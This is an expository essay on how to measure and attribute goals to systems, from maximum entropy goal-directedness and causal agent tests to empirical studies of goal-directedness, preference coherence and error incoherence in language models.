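*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better than chance a goal predicts what a system does, rather than sorting systems into agents and devices. The paper calls this measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese either to its left or to its right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. To predict its moves from the goal of getting cheese, an observer needs to assume something about how competent the mouse is. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so that the prediction assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. For a single choice, this gives each action a probability proportional to

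exp(β × expected utility of the action).

The number β measures rationality. At zero the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it takes the best action more and more reliably. A negative β describes a mouse that tends to avoid the cheese. If n actions are available, MEG is the largest value over all β of

average of [ln P_β(action taken) − ln(1/n)].

If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth −1, the best β is ln 2, which makes the predicted success rate exactly 80 per cent. The average log probability is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so MEG is 0.19 nats. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, MEG is 0.69 nats. Over 100 choices, knowing the goal would save about 28 bits in recording the first mouse's moves and 100 bits in recording the second's. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the value of the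 cheese.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying all the utilities by the same number doesn't change the score. If β stayed fixed, doubling the value of the cheese would make a reliable mouse look more goal-directed. They also prove that the score is zero for random behaviour and highest for a system that always takes the single best action. The score is also zero for any outcome the system can't affect, so the rain program scores zero for rain.

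Its MEG for accuracy is more of a problem. Suppose the program can announce any probability of a dry day from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and has settled on 0.9. No other announcement gives a shorter expected code, so its MEG for accuracy is the highest possible, ln 9 or about 2.2 nats per forecast. But the rule "it announces 0.9" predicts the program equally well without mentioning a goal. MEG compares the goal's predictions with random guessing, whereas Orseau and colleagues compare them with those of the best mechanism they can find. A high MEG therefore shows that the goal helps predict the program, but a separate comparison is needed to show that it predicts better than a mechanism does.

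Another of their theorems applies when a system can affect next week's outcome only through what happens tomorrow. The system must then score at least as highly for tomorrow's events as for next week's outcome, provided the observer considers every possible utility function over each. An observer can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal before the outcome occurs.

### Experiments on a cliff

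MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the goal in the top right. A cliff runs along the top row between them, and 30 per cent of the time the wind carries the agent one square further up than its chosen move would. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, falling off the cliff loses 10, and landing on any other square loses 1.

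For tasks with many steps, their algorithm works backwards from the last decision to find the value of each action under a given β. It then compares the points the real system earns with the points the model would earn. It raises β if the real system earns more and lowers β if the real system earns less. This procedure doesn't require a causal diagram, but it does require running different policies in the environment, so a recording of past behaviour isn't enough.

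The best policy scored 37.8 nats for the true reward. A policy that chose at random a tenth of the time scored only 2.4, and one that did so half the time scored 0.2. The first drop is probably so steep because the model gives a mistake lower probability the more reward it loses, while these policies chose at random as often beside the cliff as elsewhere. When the experimenters used a small neural network to find a utility function that fitted the behaviour better, the policy that chose at random a tenth of the time scored 26.1. A system can therefore score low for a goal it reaches fairly well if its mistakes differ from those the model predicts.

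They also made the goal easier to reach by enlarging it from one square to four. As it grew, the score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and then 16.8, before rising to 18.9. When more policies succeed at a task, success is weaker evidence that a system is trying. But when they used the network to search for a utility function, the scores stayed between about 32 and 35. The best policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares fitted it very well, even though the true reward also covered others.

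The scores also depend on which variables the observer measures. With a flexible enough utility function, any deterministic system gets the highest possible score for its own actions, because the function can reward exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. An observer can also miss a goal by leaving out the variable it concerns. For example, someone who measured a greenhouse controller only against air temperature could miss its goal of keeping the soil wet.

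The measure covers only the situations the system meets, so two nearly identical policies could get very different scores if their first moves lead them to different parts of the grid. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that an observer might distinguish real goals from accidental ones by changing the system's circumstances.

### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues had already proposed a test of this kind in *Discovering Agents* (2022). One of their objections to Orseau and colleagues is that a system with a single yes-or-no choice can already be described very briefly, so a goal can't shorten the description. The other concerns a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock's behaviour fits the goal of stopping the water, but if someone widened the pipe, the rock wouldn't adjust to close the gap.

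Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world in a different way. Their example is a mouse on ice with a square on either side. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90 per cent of the time, and the mouse slips to the opposite side 25 per cent of the time. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent. If it tries to go left, the probability is 30 per cent. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips 75 per cent of the time, trying to go left becomes the better choice. A mouse that wants the cheese and has had enough trials to notice the change should switch.

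The same method can separate ends from means. If the experimenters arrange for the mouse to get cheese equally often wherever it lands, it no longer has a reason to adjust to the ice, so its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. They can also cut an action off from all its effects, and a real decision should then stop responding to changes in how the cheese is placed.

The rain program fails this last check. Its number follows the rain whether or not the number affects anything, so the program isn't choosing the number to produce an effect. This is a clearer reason than MEG gives to deny that the program wants to be accurate.

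A thermostat by itself fails too. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold and make the room colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say much the same of reinforcement learning. Training in a changed environment would produce a different policy, but most policies don't adapt once training has finished. In their view, simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them.

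A predictor combined with its training on a fixed record adapts to changes in the scoring, but not to changes in how its forecasts affect the town. The company that keeps the bank forecaster with the lowest total loss adapts to both. If announcements no longer affected customers, the company would stop favouring the forecaster that announces 0.99.

The test has its own drawbacks. The observer has to change the system's circumstances in a way the system can detect, which is easier with a mouse than with a central bank. She also has to choose which variables to include. If she leaves out the cheese, the procedure can identify the mouse's position as what the mouse wants. MacDermott and colleagues add that Kenton and colleagues never define the "mechanism" variables their procedure relies on, such as the slipperiness of the ice. The same mouse counts as an agent only if the diagram includes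 these variables. MacDermott and colleagues also prefer to measure degrees of agency rather than give a yes-or-no answer, although they accept that their own measure may not be reliable when circumstances change.

### Intended and foreseen outcomes

Kenton and colleagues ask whether a system acts for the sake of its actions' effects, but an action usually has several effects, and the agent may want only some of them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Both outcomes follow from the fire, so watching Bob light it doesn't reveal which one he wanted.

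Ward and colleagues start from the test that an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been at least as good had it guaranteed that outcome. Suppose the payment is worth 10 to Bob, the fire costs him 2 in trouble, and he doesn't care about the car. Lighting the fire is worth 8 to him. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10, so he intended to get the payment. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and he would still light the fire, so he didn't intend the loss of the car, though he foresaw it.

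The full definition deals with harder cases. Alice might give to charity because she wants to help, look good and pay less tax, though no single reason would be enough to persuade her. Ward and colleagues look for a set of outcomes that would together make another action as good, and require that no smaller set would do. That last requirement excludes the charity's newsletter, which Alice also receives. A robot that fetches coffee intends the necessary steps as well as the result, since it would skip getting the beans if it already had some. Intention also depends on beliefs. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He didn't intend to kill his uncle in that way, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

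Ward and colleagues use "intention" in a different sense from Bratman. They analyse the reasons for which an agent acts, and set aside intentions for the future, such as the gardener's plan to water her seedlings on Wednesday. In their sense, Bob could intend to get the money even if he decided on the spot to burn the garage. Their test identifies something closer to the goal behind a choice, including the steps towards that goal.

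It also requires knowing the agent's utilities and its picture of the world, which are hard to infer for an AI system. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which an observer fixes an outcome in advance and checks whether the system changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the system would act optimally under every such change and never switches policy without gaining something. They demonstrate the behavioural version on GPT-4 and on agents that play CoinRun, a video game in which a character must reach a coin.

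One CoinRun agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, the agent ignored it and carried on to the end, so getting the coin was not by itself its reason for going there. Another agent was trained with coins in many places. When it was given a coin straight away, it no longer headed for the end, and Ward and colleagues conclude that it intended to get the coin. They didn't test every combination of outcomes that the definition requires, which they say is impractical.

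Applied loosely, the behavioural version attributes intent very readily. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it may attribute intent to any system that adapts, and that it works better the more a system resembles a rational agent. If someone kept a room warm with a wood stove, the thermostat would leave the heater off, which looks like adapting to a guaranteed outcome. But its rule would not change, and the formal definition requires a change of policy. In their tests on language models, Ward and colleagues counted a reply with a different meaning as a change of policy, because it is unclear what else would count as one in such a system. Anyone who applied this standard to the thermostat would have to say that it intends to warm the room.

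## Why behaviour alone does not single out one goal

A heater controller turns the heating on whenever a room is below 20°C and off otherwise. Most people would say that if it has a goal, the goal is to keep the room near 20°C. The tests in the previous section start from goals that an observer has already thought of. If the observer allows any goal and any beliefs, many other combinations of goal and beliefs predict every switch just as accurately.

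### A goal for every deterministic rule

McGregor and colleagues study such accounts using a deliberately simple kind of goal. They assume that an observer knows the system's policy, the rule that turns its history of inputs into its next action, even for situations the system has never met. The observer then attributes an imaginary environment to the system. This environment answers each action with a new sensor reading, and at any step it may also produce a success signal, which the system can't see. The environment represents what the system supposedly believes and wants, and it needn't resemble the real surroundings. A policy is optimal for an environment if no other policy has a higher probability of producing success at least once.

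McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, prove that a policy is the only optimal one for some attributed environment exactly when it is deterministic, meaning that it never chooses at random. To show that every deterministic policy qualifies, they construct an environment that tests whether the system follows it. At each step, this environment supplies a random reading and, if every action so far has matched the policy, produces success with probability 3/4. After one wrong action, success becomes permanently impossible. For the heater controller, this amounts to believing that leaving the heating off in a cold room even once rules out any later success.

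The controller is certain to succeed eventually in this environment, because the chance of n failures in a row is (1/4)^n. A policy that copies its first three actions and gets the fourth wrong has only four attempts, so it fails with probability (1/4)^4, or 1 in 256. Since the readings are random, every situation can arise, so any policy that differs from the controller's has at least a small chance of failing.

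A policy that chooses at random can't be better than every other policy. Suppose it tosses a fair coin to choose between a plan that succeeds 60 per cent of the time and one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time. It succeeds 70 per cent of the time, so always following the better plan would beat it. If the plans were equally good, always following either one would do just as well.

The rain program is deterministic, so it has an account of this kind too. It "believes" that announcing any number other than the one from Laplace's rule would ruin its chances. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such a belief would ever usefully explain a real agent, but their framework cannot rank attributions. The theorem shows that a policy can be the best one for some goal whatever its behaviour, as long as it makes no random choices.

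### When beliefs and goals compensate for each other

Less contrived accounts can also disagree while predicting the same actions. Suppose Sam wants his sister to hear some news at least once. He has emailed it to her, and there is a 90 per cent chance that she has read the email. If she has, she is at home, and if she hasn't, she is at the office. Sam can make one phone call. He should ring the office, which raises the chance that she hears the news from 90 to 100 per cent. Calling her home would leave it at 90 per cent, although she is probably there.

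An observer could say that Sam is sure his sister is at the office and wants to reach her now, or that he thinks she is probably at home but sees no point in telling her twice.

This is an everyday version of an example from McGregor and colleagues, who prove that an observer of an optimal policy can always give the version in which Sam is sure. At each step, she updates the attributed beliefs by Bayes' rule, using what the system has seen and done, and assumes that it hasn't succeeded yet, even if it has. McGregor and colleagues call this combination value-laden filtering. The assumption makes sense because the goal is to succeed at least once. After a success, nothing the system does can affect the goal, so its best action depends only on the cases in which it hasn't succeeded. Alternatively, the observer can attribute an environment in which success happens at most once, and then ordinary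 Bayesian updating works. Either way, she predicts the same call but credits Sam with different beliefs about where his sister is.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we can't rule out contrived accounts of an agent's behaviour by their complexity if the agent may make mistakes. In their setting, the observer knows how the environment works and knows the agent's whole policy, and has to split that policy into a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores each action in each situation. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all the agent's skill, biases and errors.

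Each row of the table gives a way of splitting the heater controller's policy.

| What the controller supposedly wants | How it supposedly plans |
|---|---|
| A room near 20 degrees | Competently |
| To follow its own rule | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To break its own rule | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Nothing | Follows its rule whatever the reward |
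| A room far from 20 degrees | Perversely, so that it gets the opposite of what it wants |

All five accounts predict that the heating comes on below 20 degrees and goes off otherwise. Watching for longer can't help, because the observer already knows what the controller does in every situation. If she could assume the controller planned perfectly, watching it in enough different environments would reveal its reward function, apart from harmless differences such as doubling every reward.

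Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program. Running a planner on a reward produces the policy, so the program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But, as with the reflexes in the previous section, it takes only a fixed length of extra program to turn a rule into a reward for obeying it, a reward for breaking it, or a planner that ignores rewards. If the controller's rule takes 40 bits, and 20 more turn it into a reward for obedience and a planner that takes the highest reward, the pair takes 60 bits. For a policy of a billion bits, the overhead would still be 20 bits.

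The account with a perverse planner differs from the sensible one by two minus signs, and it can be the shorter of the two. A programmer might describe the controller as minimising the distance from 20 degrees. Taken literally as a reward and a planner, this means that the controller is rewarded for distance from 20 and always takes the action that earns the least reward. To write the sensible account in the same language, the programmer has to negate the distance and then maximise the result. Engineers avoid the absurd reading by calling the distance a cost, but that is a decision about how to interpret the program, and the program's length does not determine it.

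Armstrong and Mindermann think the sensible account of human behaviour is longer than the degenerate ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A policy already includes what people pay, but a sensible account must also specify how much of each payment is a mistake. People disagree about such judgements across cultures, and sometimes with their own earlier answers. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and it is weak for something as simple as a heater.

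The choice of account matters to anyone who wants to help the agent. If an engineer kept the controller's goal but gave it a competent planner, the room would stay near 20 degrees under the sensible account and move as far from 20 as possible under the perverse one. Similarly, when someone buys a product after seeing an advertisement, the purchase alone doesn't show whether he learned that the product suits him or was manipulated into buying something he doesn't want. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about a helper who knows nothing about the reward function. Whatever the helper does, some reward function makes its shortfall at least half the worst possible.

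### What the theorems rule out

These results show that an observer cannot identify a system's goal from its behaviour by choosing the simplest of all possible accounts. She can still compare accounts under stated assumptions, which others can then dispute. If she assumes that the controller plans competently and that its goal is a steady temperature between 15 and 25 degrees, a few days of readings will identify 20 as the goal. Orseau and colleagues made such a comparison by allowing only four balloons as goals, and *Measuring Goal-Directedness* likewise starts from a known utility function or a stated class of them.

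The results also barely weaken claims about goals in the least demanding sense. The controller's behaviour is organised to keep the room near 20 degrees, so by definition it has that goal, and the interpretation that it wants to avoid 20 is false. The definition assumes that a system's goal is whatever it reliably brings about. This assumption is harmless for a heater but often wrong for people. Someone may want to give up smoking and still light a cigarette every evening. Dennett held that there need be no fact deeper than the competing interpretations to settle what Ella wants, but that is hard to accept in the case of a smoker who is quite sure she wants to stop.

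### Assumptions from human psychology

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge one another's preferences and errors, and often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. One is that people usually mean what they say. The smoker's statement that she wants to stop is itself behaviour, and it is also consistent with her wanting to smoke and enjoying sounding repentant.

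Machine-learning researchers often assume that agents usually choose the better option and make mistakes at random. This assumption allows for occasional slips but not habits. Suppose an observer assumes that the smoker takes the option she prefers 90 per cent of the time. Each cigarette makes the odds that she prefers smoking nine times higher, and after 30 evenings the odds exceed 10^28 to 1. Evans and colleagues instead modelled particular biases, such as a strong pull towards immediate rewards, and inferred them together with the person's preferences. An observer using such a model who saw the smoker throw away her cigarettes each morning could conclude that she wants to stop.

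This reply works well for people, because the observer already knows a lot about how humans make mistakes. It gives much less support to a claim about an octopus or a trained network, whose mistakes may not resemble ours.

### Limits on memory and computation

McGregor and colleagues suspect that attributions can be ranked using bounded rationality, the study of agents with limited resources. Such limits can change which policy is best. In their companion paper, a driver with no memory has to leave a motorway at the second of many identical exits. If he always turns, he leaves at the first exit, and if he never turns, he misses them all. If he turns with probability p at each exit, he succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 when p is one half. Tossing a coin at each exit is therefore the only best policy for a driver without memory, so a goal can single out random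 behaviour when the agent has limits.

But limiting a system's memory doesn't rule out contrived accounts. The heater controller beats every other policy in its testing environment, so it also beats those that use no more memory than it does. To exclude such accounts, the observer would have to limit the beliefs she attributes to the system, for example by rejecting beliefs that are as complicated as the policy they explain.

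Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting an account's running time as well as its length. On the account where the controller wants to follow its own rule, the planner would take extra time to run the rule again for every action it considers, but it can include a shortcut that recognises this kind of reward and runs the rule once. The account on which the controller wants nothing doesn't need a shortcut. Requiring the reward and the planner to be equally complicated wouldn't single out one goal either, since an account could use one degenerate split in some situations and a different one in the rest.

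### Kosoy's measure

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposes a different comparison. Instead of adding up the length of the whole account, her measure credits a goal with how rarely a random policy does as well at it, then subtracts the goal's own complexity:

score = −log2(probability that a random policy does at least as well) − bits needed to state the goal.

Suppose the goal of staying near 20 degrees takes 10 bits to state, and only one random policy in 2^30 does as well as the controller. The score is then 30 − 10 = 20 bits in favour of the goal. The other figures in the table are also invented, and the controller's rule is still assumed to take 40 bits.

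| Supposed goal | Rarity of doing as well, in bits | Bits to state the goal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A room near 20 degrees | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| To follow its own rule | 40 | 45 | −5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| A room far from 20 degrees | 0 | 11 | −11 |

Very few policies follow the controller's rule exactly, which would earn credit for the goal of following it, but stating that goal requires stating the rule, and this cancels the credit. Almost any policy does at least as well as the controller at keeping the room far from 20 degrees, so that goal earns no credit. The measure therefore rules out the contrived accounts that simplicity alone could not rule out.

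The score depends on what counts as a random policy. If a coin toss decided every action, only one policy in 2^100 would leave the heating off for 100 steps, so a disconnected switch would score highly for the goal of keeping the heating off, which has a short description. The remedy is to draw policies as random programs, with shorter programs more likely, as in Solomonoff's mixture. "Always off" is a short program, so it would be drawn often and the switch would get a low score.

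With random programs, though, the limit from the previous section applies again, so no goal can score more than the length of a general planner, however much skill the behaviour seems to require. One version of Kosoy's measure therefore also penalizes computation, which weakens the limit just as the penalty on slow programs did in the previous section. The penalty grows with the logarithm of the running time, so searching through 2^n possibilities adds about as much to it as storing n bits.

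This is the best of the replies that rely on behaviour, but it still assumes that a system is good at getting what it wants. The smoker is good at getting cigarettes and bad at avoiding them, so by this measure she wants to smoke. The measure also gives about the same score to goals that are usually achieved together, such as "keep the room at 20" and "keep the thermometer at 20", unless the observer includes situations in which the thermometer is wrong. Kosoy aims to find behaviour that would serve the system's goal, not necessarily to identify the goal exactly, but someone who tried to serve the controller by warming only its thermometer would leave the room cold.

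### Evidence from inside the system

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking inside the agent. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a full house. Bob can beat her only if he has four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. Her call fits two reward functions that are exact opposites for this hand. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the tens.

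If Alice were a program, her code might show which goal she had. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if that chance was above one half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below one half. The code would help only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represented that chance. A brain has no such labels, so researchers would first have to find out what its states represent.

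An engineer who opened the heater controller might find the number 20 stored in its memory. If changing the number to 22 made the room settle at 22, this would support the view that the controller has a separate target rather than the view that it only wants to follow a fixed rule. It wouldn't rule out the perverse planner, because the engineer would find the same code either way. She would still have to assume that the planner works for the goal and not against it.

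Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, also argue that behaviour can mislead, since the best poker player at a table may lose through bad luck. They propose a test of how a system processes information, and divide systems into three classes:

- Class I systems turn each input directly into an output and have no memory.
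- Class II systems remember something about past inputs but transform inputs by a fixed rule.
- Class III systems change the rule itself in response to their own earlier outputs.

On this proposal, only a Class III system can be an agent, though belonging to Class III isn't enough to make it one.

Kagan and colleagues simulated a thermostatic switch and two memristors, electrical components whose resistance depends on past voltages. They fed each device a repeating signal and plotted its output against its input. The switch produced two straight lines. The ordinary memristor repeated the same loop, which showed that it had memory. The adaptive memristor's loop drifted as the device adjusted its sensitivity. The test still relies on behaviour because it measures only inputs and outputs, but it uses controlled conditions and doesn't require the observer to guess at a goal.

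The classification isn't yet precise enough to settle disputed cases. Kagan and colleagues put classical on/off thermostats in Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II. A timer controls their simulated switch, so it doesn't respond to temperature. The line between Class II and Class III also depends on how one describes the device. An engineer could treat the adaptive memristor's sensitivity as another part of its stored state, and the whole device would then follow a fixed set of equations.

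A chess program that never changes its search procedure would apparently fail the condition, although it has a goal, winning, in the least demanding sense of the word. The condition may still be right for some richer kind of agency, but an observer can't use it to determine which goal a system has. The adaptive memristor satisfies the condition, and its equations include target values for its internal activity. An observer could say that the memristor wants to reach those targets, that it wants to follow its equations, or that it wants nothing.

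## Evidence about goals in current AI systems

An observer who can't rule out other possible goals can still test whether the goal she attributes to a system predicts what it does next. For example, the claim that an AI assistant wants to finish its task should help her predict its behavior on tasks she hasn't yet seen it attempt. Since early 2025, researchers have tested such claims on language models, mostly ones trained further to act as assistants or agents.

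### Effort on an assigned task

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compared what models achieve with what they are able to achieve. They define goal-directedness as a propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. By this definition a clumsy bricklayer who does her best is fully goal-directed, and a skilled one who rushes isn't. The score is

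GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of choosing at random, and R* is the result the model would get by making full use of its abilities.

The tasks took place in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure any block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of 10 per cent. With five blocks, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. Suppose a model could average 17.2 cm if it fully used its ability to measure, but its towers average only 16.1 cm. It then scores 0.5, because it gained 1.1 cm over the random average when it could have gained 2.2 cm.

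To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues gave each model the parts of the task separately. They asked the model for the height of a single block, recorded its errors, and simulated 10,000 towers built with errors of that size. In another task, the model divided the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia interrupted it. The last task combined all of this with measuring the blocks.

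All eight models, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, fell short of full goal-directedness on the tasks that required measuring, though the shortfall may be due to chance for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. In one case, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then started building. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, larger than any block could be.

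The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, the order was also similar when a tower kept collapsing and the model could either rebuild it or give up. Someone who had watched the models do one task could therefore partly predict how they would do on another. This favours Dennett's view, because a pattern in behaviour carried over to new cases.

The results reveal much less about where the pattern comes from. Training may have rewarded short answers, and Everitt and colleagues point out that a background aim such as brevity could compete with careful measuring. On the character view, the model might be portraying an assistant of ordinary diligence. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers and telling it not to bother made them worse, which fits either explanation. All the tasks involved stacking blocks, and the models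 date from April 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about newer systems in other kinds of work.

### Consistent preferences

Those goals came from the prompt. *Utility Engineering* (2025) looks for preferences that nobody assigned. It asks models to choose between outcomes and checks whether their choices fit a single utility function.

Consistent choices are a real pattern in Dennett's sense. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, so recording a model's choice in every pair takes 45 bits. If the choices follow one ranking, about 22 bits are enough to specify the ranking, which determines every choice. A model that answered at random would produce a consistent ranking about once in ten million attempts. The paper also checks whether models value gambles as a utility function requires. For example, if a model's utilities for three outcomes are 10, 6 and 0, it should prefer the middle outcome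 to an even chance of the other two, which has an expected utility of 5.

According to the paper, models' preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable, and this is evidence of emerging value systems that shape what models do. The coherence supports describing the models by their preferences. But these are stated preferences, and a character in a novel can have very consistent opinions about outcomes that the author doesn't care about. A network that had learned to predict one consistent Assistant character would also give consistent answers. The result therefore fits the character view as well as it fits Dennett's, and on its own it doesn't show whether a model has a value system or just good knowledge of how such an assistant would answer.

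Results also depend on how the question is asked. When a question offers only two options, an indifferent model still has to choose one, and small habits of wording can then look like a preference. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) removed the answer options from questions about AI risk and let models reply freely. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample to a question about being disconnected. This suggests that a ranking obtained from fixed options may not predict what the same model says, let alone does, when given no options. It doesn't refute the finding of coherent choices, which came from different questions and a different format.

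A stronger test would give the model some control over the outcomes. For example, if a model's ranking of charities predicted how it spent a budget when nobody had mentioned preferences, the ranking would be guiding its actions as people expect a desire to.

### Steady errors and scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues asked whether models fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by being inconsistent. They split a model's error into bias, which is the error of its average behaviour, and variance, which is how much its behaviour varies between attempts.

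Suppose two heaters should keep a room at 20 degrees. One always settles at 23, so its squared error is 9 and all of it is bias. The other settles at 17 half the time and at 23 the other half. Its average squared error is also 9, but its average temperature is correct, so all of the error is variance. Hägele and colleagues define

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance),

which is 0 for the first heater and 1 for the second. An observer could say that the first heater "wants" 23 degrees and predict it perfectly. No single target would predict the other one.

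They measured this in Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and the questions about AI risk. On all of these tasks, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had similar accuracy but clearly higher incoherence.

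Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, although this second trend was noisy. A separate experiment used small transformers trained to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these transformers grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seem to have learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

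Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems may cause harm in the way industrial accidents do, and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their evidence counts against attributing many everyday failures to a hidden goal. They also give some support to the view that a predictor has no goals of its own, because they regard a language model before reinforcement learning as producing sequences without optimising anything, and say it has to be trained to act as an optimiser.

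On software tasks, if a model's code passes a test with probability p, the average error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence for that test is p. A model that fails one time in ten has an error-incoherence of 0.9, compared with 0 for a model that always fails. A competent system that occasionally fails can therefore have high incoherence. This doesn't explain the difference in incoherence between longer and shorter attempts, whose average scores were similar, but it is a reason not to equate incoherence with having no goals.

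Varied results also don't imply varied aims. A thief trying to open a safe never tries the same combination twice, but his goal stays the same. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, that the score in their tasks rewarded what the designers intended. They expect bias to dominate as models improve if the training objective rewards something else.

### Whether anyone can measure goals objectively

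In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that any of these measurements reveals a property of the system alone. Their main reason is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs towards cheese might want that piece, any cheese, the protein in it, or an end to its hunger. An observer could test each possibility by swapping the cheese for something else, but every test leaves finer distinctions open.

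Goals are harder to infer when agents reason about each other. Suppose two mice compete for the cheese and one walks away from it. The second mouse has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends on what the first mouse thinks the second will do. An observer inferring either mouse's goal must model this reasoning too, and the calculations quickly become impractical. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, for instance, assumes a single decision-maker in an environment with no other reasoning agents.

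Rajcic and Søgaard also argue against finding goals inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks. They then trained further classifiers to identify each network's task from its raw weights, but these did no better than chance. They infer that many different sets of weights can realise the same goal, so that goals leave no distinctive trace.

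The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. Reading the difference between the two kinds of network directly from their weights failed, but testing them on examples from both tasks would probably have told them apart. Most researchers who look for goals instead examine a network's activity while it works. Sorting points into two groups is also a poor stand-in for pursuing an outcome.

Rajcic and Søgaard's conceptual argument is better, and it favours a less realist version of Dennett's view. They hold that a measurement reveals only a relation between a system and the framework used to describe it. But the same is true of code length, which is definite once someone has fixed a language. If the vocabulary and the alternatives are stated, a claim that the mouse wants cheese can still turn out to be wrong tomorrow. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that such measures may be useful in practice, and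 recommend placing agents in realistic simulations to see how their behaviour persists or changes. Someone who believes in goals could run the same simulations to test a forecast.

### Looking for goals inside a model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes of internal representations. The agent's performance held up when the experimenters changed its surroundings in ways that left the task equally hard, as mirroring a maze does. It also handled tasks in which it had to reach one thing to get another. But irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. An observer who assumed the agent had its assigned goal would therefore predict its behaviour well in a mirrored maze, but less well in a maze containing such cues.

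The experimenters then used probes to test whether goal-relevant information could be read from the agent's internal activity before and after it reasoned. A successful probe is hard to interpret because the goal it finds may be someone else's, as when the chess model inferred that a player wanted a draw.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes interpreting AI systems in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that the soil is dry or wanting it to be wet. His ideal is a "thought log", a record of the attitudes a system has at each moment. Many current tools find less than this. For example, a feature that becomes active whenever soil comes up identifies a topic but doesn't specify a proposition. It also doesn't distinguish believing that the soil is wet from wanting it to be wet, or from expecting a user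 to want it to be.

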